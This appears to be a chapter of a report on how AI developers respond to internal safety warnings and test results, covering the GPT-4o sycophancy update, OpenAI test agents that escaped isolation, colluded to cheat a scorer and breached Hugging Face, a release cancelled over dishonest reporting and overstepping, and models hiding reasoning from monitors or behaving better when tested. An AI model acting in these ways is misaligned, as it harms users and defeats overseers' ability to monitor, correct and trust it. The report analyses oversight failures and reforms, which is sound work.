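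The old promise was valuable because it applied even when Anthropic stood to lose a lot by keeping it. Anthropic withdrew it openly and explained why, which Stelling and colleagues contrasted with unexplained changes at xAI and Google. But even an open withdrawal makes it easier to ignore a bad test result. Continuing without adequate safeguards would have broken the old promise, while the new policy mainly requires Anthropic to explain why the benefits justify the risk.

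### Models used only inside the company

A developer may use a model for months without releasing it (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026). Developers increasingly use such models to write code, run experiments and produce training data for later models. Even before release, a model that was working against its developer could tamper with safety research or poison its successor's training data.

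Companies usually publish a system card when they release a model, so a model they keep internal may not have one. The three frameworks cover internal use, but less fully than release.

| Developer | What its framework requires of a model used only internally |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stronger security at the High level. Before large-scale internal use of a model that is High in cybersecurity, safeguards in case it acts against OpenAI's intentions. At the Critical level, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
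| Anthropic | A published analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks, from sabotage or automated research, than those it has already analysed |
| Google DeepMind | Adequate security for the model itself. Further safeguards if the model could greatly speed up AI research or act by stealth, and Google considers the internal use high-risk |

Under Google's framework, the developer in the example would have to show that its safeguards against biological misuse were adequate before releasing the model, but not before using it internally. This makes some sense, since an employee is less likely to want a biological weapon than someone among millions of public users. That reasoning is weaker if the danger comes from the model itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, praises that version for addressing such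 dangers during internal use but criticizes it for not specifying how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

Anthropic's 30-day deadline for the analysis starts when it decides that an internal model poses greater risks, not when staff start using the model. If staff use it for two months before that decision, outsiders could wait three months for the analysis. Until then, they may not know that the model exists, whereas investors in Dye's theory of disclosure know that the company exists and might have news.

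California's law on advanced AI requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice asks developers to describe how they use their models. Charnock and colleagues found that neither specifies what information about internal use developers should disclose. They proposed that developers report, among other things, how long models work without human direction, how many changes to the training system a human expert reviews, and whether testers have tried to get the model to fool its monitors.

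Developers have some good reasons to keep such details private. Competitors could infer from a sudden shift of computing power to internal research that a new model is coming, and speed up their own work. Charnock and colleagues suggested publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They acknowledged that this wouldn't remove the risk to a company's reputation, because a regulator might still dislike what it saw.

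In one example of what outside access can achieve, David Rein of the AI testing organisation METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company and found several new vulnerabilities.

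## AI warnings that were overridden

An outside tester like Rein gets a few weeks with a developer's systems, but the developer's own staff use them every day and may notice a problem much earlier. At least twice, OpenAI has gone ahead despite an internal warning and later had to change course. In April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, although some of its testers thought the new version felt wrong. In 2026, according to The New York Times, it kept its testing on schedule after two employees told executives that the company wasn't monitoring the models properly. OpenAI's models later broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

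### How an update made GPT-4o flatter people

*Sycophancy* in an AI model is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them. In Prendergast's model, an engineer repeats her manager's opinion because her bonus depends on his approval. An AI model can learn sycophancy in a similar way.

When OpenAI updates a model, it has the model write many answers, scores them with several *reward signals*, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, and another whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial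 on its own.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If user feedback counts for 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 7.2 to 5.8. Engineers are considering two changes, each of which would raise that share by 10 percentage points. With either change alone, the frank answer still scores higher, by 6.8 to 6.2. With both, the flattering answer scores higher, by 6.6 to 6.4, and training starts to favour flattery.

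Users sometimes reward flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a study in which Anthropic used 266 common misconceptions to test models that predict which answers people will prefer. The models often rated a well-written answer that confirmed the user's mistake above an accurate one.

### Two accounts of the warning

OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check before the launch.

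| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, and answers about subjects such as suicide | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Trial with a small share of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users liked it and were more likely to come back daily |
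| Conversations with expert testers | How the model came across in use | Some testers said it felt "slightly off" |

OpenAI's published rules for its models prohibited sycophancy, but none of the automated tests that could have stopped the launch measured it. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

OpenAI published its explanation a week after the launch. Six months later, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gave a more detailed account in The New York Times. It was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was.

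| | OpenAI, May 2025 | The New York Times, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the testers noticed | The model felt slightly off, and some testers were worried about its tone and style | It was too eager to keep the conversation going, and praised users excessively |
| Whether anyone identified sycophancy | Nobody explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing, though staff had discussed the risk for some time | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss it |
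| Why OpenAI launched | Users in the trial had responded well | Performance metrics, including how often users came back, won out over the team's doubts |

Both accounts could be accurate. A tester might have complained about the model's tone in a formal review and discussed flattery with colleagues on Slack. In that case, OpenAI's statement was correct but left out the part that made the warning look more serious. The employees may also have remembered their doubts as clearer than they had been, since by November everyone knew they had been right. The dates and wording of the Slack messages would help settle this.

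On either account, OpenAI overrode the warning rather than suppressing it. The people making the decision knew about the testers' doubts and considered holding the update back because of them. But if the team had clearly identified sycophancy, OpenAI's public explanation concealed some of what it knew.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and users began complaining almost at once. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. According to Georgetown Law, another said they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of them. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. On 2 May it said launching the update had been "the wrong call".

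The complaints showed that the testers were right that something was wrong with the model's manner, but not that the update had caused lasting psychological harm. Nobody could have established such harm in four days, and neither account mentions the testers predicting it.

OpenAI reversed much faster than Merck or DuPont, partly because it had a previous version ready to restore and users could see the fault. Users may also have spotted it sooner than people in the trial because they could compare responses. Someone whom ChatGPT calls a genius may be pleased at first, but will realise the compliment means nothing after seeing thousands of people post the same one.

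### When numbers should outrank experts

The software developer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to overrule its expert testers on the basis of automated tests and user trials. The decision is understandable, because the trials involved many more people than the expert testing did, and a manager could compare the results with those for earlier updates. The testers couldn't say how serious the problem was. They also had to justify a delay, much as Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the boosters were unsafe. The trials also measured something OpenAI wanted, since by April 2025 the rate at which users came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

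Trusting numbers over experts is often the right policy when both are predicting the same thing. In a 2000 review of 136 such studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, the psychologist William Grove and colleagues found that statistical formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than experts. But OpenAI's user trial measured whether people liked the model, while its testers were judging whether it behaved well.

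Suppose a company prepares 1,000 updates, of which 100 are seriously sycophantic. A user trial gives good results for 90% of the sycophantic updates and 80% of the sound ones, because people tend to like flattery. Expert testers object to 70% of the sycophantic updates and 20% of the sound ones. Suppose the company then replaces the user trial with a test designed to detect sycophancy, which passes 10% of the sycophantic updates and 95% of the sound ones. For simplicity, assume that the testers' objections don't depend on the results of the trial or the test.

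| | User trial | Test for sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic updates that pass | 90 | 10 |
| Sound updates that pass | 720 | 855 |
| Sycophantic updates that pass but testers object to | 63 | 7 |
| Sound updates that pass but testers object to | 144 | 171 |
| Chance that an update is sycophantic if it passes and testers object | 30% | 4% |

If a delay costs $1 million and launching a sycophantic update costs $10 million, the company should delay whenever the chance of sycophancy is above 10%. So it should heed the testers if it has only a good user trial, but launch despite their objections if the update has passed the test for sycophancy. The same vague complaint deserves more weight in the first case because the user trial provides almost no evidence about the fault that worries the testers. A good trial result even raises the chance of sycophancy slightly, from 10% to 11%.

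OpenAI also had evidence that frequent use was a poor measure of users' well-being. In late 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. But the finding was a reason to be wary of using how often people returned to choose between updates.

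After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if testers' judgement was the only evidence and user trials looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. The tests are probably the more useful change. In the example, blocking every update that testers objected to would stop 180 sound updates to catch 70 sycophantic ones, so it helps to turn a vague objection into something the company can measure. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had not arranged independent verification of its fixes.

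### The retirement of GPT-4o

The version OpenAI restored in April was also sycophantic. It dated from late March, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the last couple of updates had made the model too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because the March version was better at maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore left hundreds of millions of people with a milder form of the problem.

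The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how many would have had a crisis anyway. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had killed himself in April, sued OpenAI. Adam had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, so the problem his parents complained of was not limited to the four days of the April update. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

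That August, OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less and challenged delusional ideas more. Many users wanted the old model back, and the company quickly restored it for paying subscribers. In October, Altman promised to keep GPT-4o available to paying adults. That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

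OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Its official reason was declining use, with only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still choosing the model each day. But it had already restricted GPT-4o to paying customers, which would have kept that share low, and 0.1% could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, officials had said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm. The week before, a California judge had ruled to consolidate 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone.

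The lawsuits probably contributed to the decision to retire GPT-4o, but so did the existence of a replacement. DuPont's decision to give up CFCs was similar in this respect, but DuPont accepted the scientific panel's conclusions, while OpenAI did not mention harm in its official reason for retiring the model. The retirement also left some users worse off. A man in Arizona told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide.

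### A warning about monitoring

In *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported for the Times in September 2026 that two OpenAI employees had emailed senior executives months before the break-in at Hugging Face to say they were worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the article's text in DT Next, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no new security measures in response.

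Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said that the company took all security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. In the remarks quoted, he did not deny that the emails existed or dispute what the executives had written. The Times had seen messages about the warning, so its account did not depend entirely on the employees' memories. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which it disclosed in the article.

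In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, with weaker safeguards than it uses for the public. The models ran as *agents*, which carry out long tasks without supervision. OpenAI had tried to cut them off from the internet and from each other, but some got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dated the height of the attack to 11–13 July. The agents took some of Hugging Face's internal data and also got into part of OpenAI's own systems.

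Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

### The signs that OpenAI missed

OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report that it had several chances to notice something was wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert in June.

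| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handled the July incident did not know about the message board or grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity by agents | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
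| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents brought down an internal service | Security staff fixed and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed |
| 19 July | A security tool raised another alert | OpenAI began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

These failures differ from the executives' reported answer to the two employees. The team that saw the signs in May may not have realised how much they mattered, and there is no evidence that anyone withheld the signs to protect a launch, so this looks like a failure of communication rather than suppression. In June, the on-call staff overrode a warning, perhaps without knowing what the other team had seen a month earlier. Similarly, before Challenger's launch, people in different parts of the organisation each had a piece of the evidence.

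OpenAI described its responsibility in two slightly different ways on the same day. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to a quicker response. In its shorter public summary, it wrote that they "should have" done so.

### What METR and Redwood found

OpenAI gave the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised channel to help each other cheat on the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they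 could trick it. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat, but their reasoning showed concern that the scorer would reject answers obtained that way. Many of them carried on attacking Hugging Face for days, which didn't improve their scores because, according to OpenAI, the scorer made no such check. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around the limits of their environment. As with GPT-4o, the company had rewarded something easy to score, and the models learned behaviour it didn't want.

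METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but they agreed to study only the agents' behaviour in connection with the attack, and nearly all their data covered 7–13 July. Their remit excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. Their findings therefore can't show whether executives should have listened to the two employees, or whether closer monitoring would have prevented the attack.

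The best evidence on monitoring comes from OpenAI. Before July, it had automated monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many of its largest training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the records of the incident through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the point where the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

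That result is probably somewhat flattering, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring after studying this incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the staff who received one in June let the test continue. Still, the replay supports the two employees' main complaint, that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its tests well enough, and the summer's events vindicated it. The Times did not report that they had predicted an attack on another company, or say whether they had these particular tests in mind.

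### Whether the executives were wrong at the time

If the Times is right, the executives heard the warning and went ahead, so this was an override. It would have been strategic ignorance only if they had avoided monitoring for fear of what it might reveal, but they reportedly cited the schedule.

The executives may have had some good arguments. They had to weigh this concern against others that came to nothing, though no newspaper has reported how many there were. OpenAI had also tested the closed environment and believed it would contain the agents. The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws, so an executive in the spring might reasonably have thought an escape quite unlikely.

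Even a low chance of an escape was enough to justify better monitoring. Suppose, using invented figures, that extending the monitors to these tests would have cost $5 million in computing and delay, and that an escape would cost OpenAI and its victims $500 million. Monitoring that was certain to stop an escape would be worth buying if the chance of one was above 1%. If it worked only half the time, the threshold would be 2%. The executives might have thought the chance was even lower in the spring, but that was much harder to maintain after late May, when one of their own teams had seen agents reaching the internet. OpenAI already had the monitors, which suggests that extending them would have been cheap compared with the possible damage.

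The tests were meant to find out how dangerous the models were, and the employees reportedly wanted closer monitoring, which would have given OpenAI more of that information. The schedule would have been a better reason for refusing if they had asked OpenAI to stop testing altogether, because the company would then have known less about what it was about to release.

### What changed after the attack

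The employees' emails had no visible effect, whereas the attack led to new rules within weeks. OpenAI could hardly treat the matter as internal once the victim was another company that had already disclosed the break-in. It paused some training, and it now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models can use tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default in June, when the test could continue unless someone decided to stop it.

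An early test of the new system gave mixed results. When a model in training got onto the internet in September, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later, Business Today reported. But the safeguards had failed to prevent this, and according to DT Next, a later review found other unauthorised access that OpenAI hadn't detected.

After the attack on Hugging Face, METR called on AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In November OpenAI named four organisations that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One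 of them, METR, will also examine how well OpenAI monitors its models, which its summer investigation had to leave out. OpenAI said that the arrangement also supported its commitments under a White House accord. In October the company had dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had helped investigate the attack. The employees claim that the stated reasons were a pretext, which OpenAI denies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

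Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation in September and said it was reckless of OpenAI to continue testing after detecting the agents' behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). California sued in November, alleging that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape while assuring the public that it kept its testing under strict controls and constant oversight (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). If a court found that OpenAI knew those assurances were false, the case would involve concealment as well as an override.

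OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified, and pointed to the reports it had published, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other developers have disclosed similar incidents, but that doesn't answer the complaint that OpenAI's executives had heard a specific warning. If the case gets far enough for the state to demand internal documents, it may reveal the employees' full emails, including when they wrote them and which tests they meant.

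## AI test results that stopped or limited a release

OpenAI overrode the warnings about GPT-4o and, reportedly, about monitoring, but in several cases in 2026 an unwelcome test result changed a developer's plans. Anthropic withheld one model from the general public because it was so good at hacking. OpenAI limited what customers could do with one model, cancelled the release of another, and stopped training its most capable models for 11 days.

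### Models that are too good at hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them, a skill useful to both defenders and attackers. Anthropic offered the model only to selected organisations, for defensive work. It said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this, so the restriction was the company's judgement rather than the automatic result of crossing a threshold. Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model, although publicly calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good advertising.

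OpenAI got a similar result that summer, and its *Preparedness Framework* did apply. A model reaches the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework requires safeguards during the development of any Critical model, even one OpenAI never plans to release.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. This was fairly cautious, because OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence when it could have waited for something firmer.

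OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until 28 August. Many other Astra jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems, and safety research had priority.

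OpenAI said the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It did not estimate what the delays cost, so outsiders can't tell how great the cost was.

OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra in early September, less than four weeks after first saying the model might be Critical. At launch, only a group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities, with wider access for defenders to follow. OpenAI also monitored every public use of the model that involved tools. The company reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many alerts for serious misbehaviour as its Sol model. That is encouraging, but half as many alerts needn't mean half the harm, because a more capable model might do more damage each time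 it misbehaves.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an upgrade, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but said on 28 September that it wouldn't. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had become less lazy but worse in two other ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

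These faults may be hard to separate from the improvement. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to book a meeting room and the booking system refuses it access. A lazy agent gives up, while a persistent one asks for access. An agent that is too persistent might find a colleague's password, use it, and report only that the room is booked. Training that rewards booked rooms can encourage using the password as much as asking for access. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the company had to find the right balance between staying within scope and avoiding laziness.

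NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the objection came from OpenAI's own researchers, and quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, and it did so here. The researchers' complaint was also much clearer than the GPT-4o testers' remark that the model felt "slightly off", and that probably made it easier to act on.

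Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in October, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", which concerns whether a model is honest about obstacles it meets. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. So OpenAI released models that more often showed a fault similar to one that had stopped their predecessor.

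OpenAI may still have applied the same standard both times. The card compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, not with the cancelled version, whose dishonesty may have been more frequent or more serious. The company also disclosed the problem in the card. To check whether OpenAI lowered its standard, outsiders would need scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and the cancelled version on the same test, and the score OpenAI considers a failure.

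Even those scores might mislead, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. Suppose a model misreports its work in 10% of ordinary tasks but only 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 5.5%. If a later version recognises 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 1.9%, although the model is no more honest in ordinary use. A company could then follow its rules and still release a model it should have held back.

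### The September pause and the November rules

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The company had said that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as The Siasat Daily's *Amid safety and security concerns, OpenAI delays latest model* reported. Unlike cancelling one release, pausing training can delay every later model.

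During the pause, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, which The Indian Express described in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines are based on the *safety case*, already used in aviation and nuclear power, in which the people who want to go ahead must argue from evidence that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Thiokol's engineers had instead been expected to show that the launch was unsafe. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", and the guidelines did not cover how it uses or releases a model after training.

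OpenAI set out rules for all three stages in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

| Stage | What OpenAI says it does |
|---|---|
| Research | Trains models without live internet access, has other models try to break out of the closed environment, and automatically pauses the work if a model gets online |
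| Use by employees | Tests beforehand whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors would notice unsafe actions |
| Public release | Runs more safety tests, studies the alerts from internal use, and has outsiders test its most capable models |

OpenAI built a system called Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. If Control Room fails, the most capable research models also stop.

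The automatic pause is probably the most important of these changes, because on-call staff can no longer let a test continue after a model has reached the internet, as they did in June. The safety reviews still depend on the judgement of people who may be under pressure to release models. OpenAI acknowledged that asking for stronger evidence slows its releases.

### Why these findings prevailed

OpenAI might have acted because its procedures had improved, because of the Hugging Face breach, because officials were watching, or because holding a model back had few drawbacks by then. Each explanation fits some of the decisions better than others.

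| OpenAI's decision | Did its framework call for it? | Most recent incident | What it could still sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing internal work on Astra, 7 August | Yes, if Astra was Critical | The Hugging Face breach in July | Its earlier models |
| Limiting Astra's hacking functions, September | It called for safeguards, but not for this one in particular | The same breach | Astra's other functions |
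| Pausing training and testing, 20 September | Possibly, since a safeguard had failed during development | A model in training had just got online | Everything already on sale |
| Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | No, since neither fault is a capability threshold | The same episode, eight days earlier | GPT-6 Astra and two other new models |

The framework's rules explain the first decision fairly well. Since April 2025, they had required safeguards during the development of Critical models, and OpenAI applied this requirement before it was certain that Astra qualified as Critical. The rules explain the cancellation less well, because the framework had no threshold for honesty or asking permission.

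The breach probably had a large effect, since OpenAI named it as one reason for the August measures. But it can't explain why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview three months before the breach.

It is harder to tell whether official scrutiny influenced OpenAI. The company announced the cancellation a day before both its annual developer conference and a meeting between technology executives and President Trump. Appearing careful would have been useful then, but a company planning an October release would have had to decide at about that time anyway. OpenAI published the November rules in the same week that California sued it over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents, ITPro reported. OpenAI had started strengthening its monitoring and isolation in the summer, so the lawsuit might explain when it published the rules but not most of what they require.

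Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI little. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, OpenAI had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and a spokesperson said more models would follow soon. Suppose a company earns $500 million a week from its current model and an upgrade would add 2%. Delaying the upgrade by seven weeks would cost $70 million. If the company had no other model to sell, the same delay would cost $3.57 billion. A test result that implied $200 million of expected harm would justify the first delay but not the second.

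Having a substitute model isn't enough by itself to stop a release, though. OpenAI had an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025 and still launched the update. By September 2026 it also had a clearer complaint, a promise to block launches over bad behaviour, and a very public attack to explain. These probably all helped, but we can't tell from one cancellation which were necessary. A better test of OpenAI's procedures would be how it responds to a bad result for a model it badly needs when nobody outside the company is paying attention.

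### What staff told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to control in some tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the monitors. Some staff thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

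An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that, to improve security, it had delayed the first phase of training for a recent model. In the replies quoted, neither company denied that staff had these doubts.

The report is good evidence of a serious debate inside both companies, but weaker evidence of how many people held each view, because the companies have thousands of employees and the worried ones may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Anonymous accounts also don't let outsiders see the test results or compare them with a threshold. The claim about hidden reasoning has some published support, since OpenAI reported in its card that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

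Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) pointed out that neither company had announced a general halt to releases. OpenAI began offering a new version of GPT-6.2 Sol in ChatGPT the day before the Axios report. The staff's doubts were about more powerful models that OpenAI had not released, so this release doesn't contradict them. Two days before the report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that the industry limit the most powerful systems until there were reliable ways to control them, but this was not a promise to stop.

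### The risk of keeping a model inside

One option under discussion was to keep the most capable models inside the companies and let outsiders use them only through limited products, such as tools for science or mathematics. This would make it harder for outsiders to misuse a model, for example to break into a hospital's computers. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because of that risk. The option would do less about GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, which were in the model's own behaviour and could cause trouble for OpenAI's staff as well as for customers.

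Suppose a model oversteps its instructions once in every 100,000 tasks. If the public gave it 10 million tasks a day and staff gave it 100,000, it would overstep 100 times a day outside the company and once inside. Withholding the model from the public would prevent the outside incidents but not the inside one. If the inside incident did 100 times as much harm as each outside one, withholding the model would remove only half of the expected harm.

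An internal mistake could plausibly be much worse than a public one. OpenAI lets staff connect models to the internet, the company's messaging system, its code and parts of its infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI warned in its GPT-6.2 system card that a model used for research could alter test results or produce unsuitable training data. This work might look ordinary but weaken the safety measures of later models. Fewer people would also notice an internal problem, whereas users spotted GPT-4o's flattery within days because so many of them were comparing its answers.

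OpenAI said that, based on retrospective testing, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from an internal test. If so, a model released with full safeguards can be less dangerous than the same model tested internally without them. Jain said that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company too, but had "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, which suggests a lower bar for internal use. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

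A developer that withholds a model from release gives up less than it seems to, because its staff can still use the model to write code and run experiments. Pausing training or internal use is therefore stronger evidence of restraint than cancelling a launch. OpenAI's pauses in August and September were of this stronger kind, although both were short and followed incidents that the company could hardly ignore.

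Outsiders may soon know more about the internal use of AI models. Apollo Research, one of the four groups OpenAI has admitted as assessors, plans to have six people work inside the company for four months, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Among other things, they will examine whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert the company's safeguards while staff were using the models, and whether the company could have detected the reasoning behind such an attempt.

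## Control over what AI staff may publish or report

Apollo's assessors will be able to examine OpenAI's records, but they will also depend on what its staff are willing to tell them. Outsiders learn about an AI company's findings when its researchers publish papers, when it reports an incident, and when employees talk to them or resign and speak in public. The company can restrict all of these channels, often for respectable reasons.

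### Papers that went through internal review

Most companies check their researchers' papers before publication. Reviewers may catch errors, trade secrets or instructions that would help an attacker. They may also hold a paper back because it makes the company look bad, and they can usually cite a different reason.

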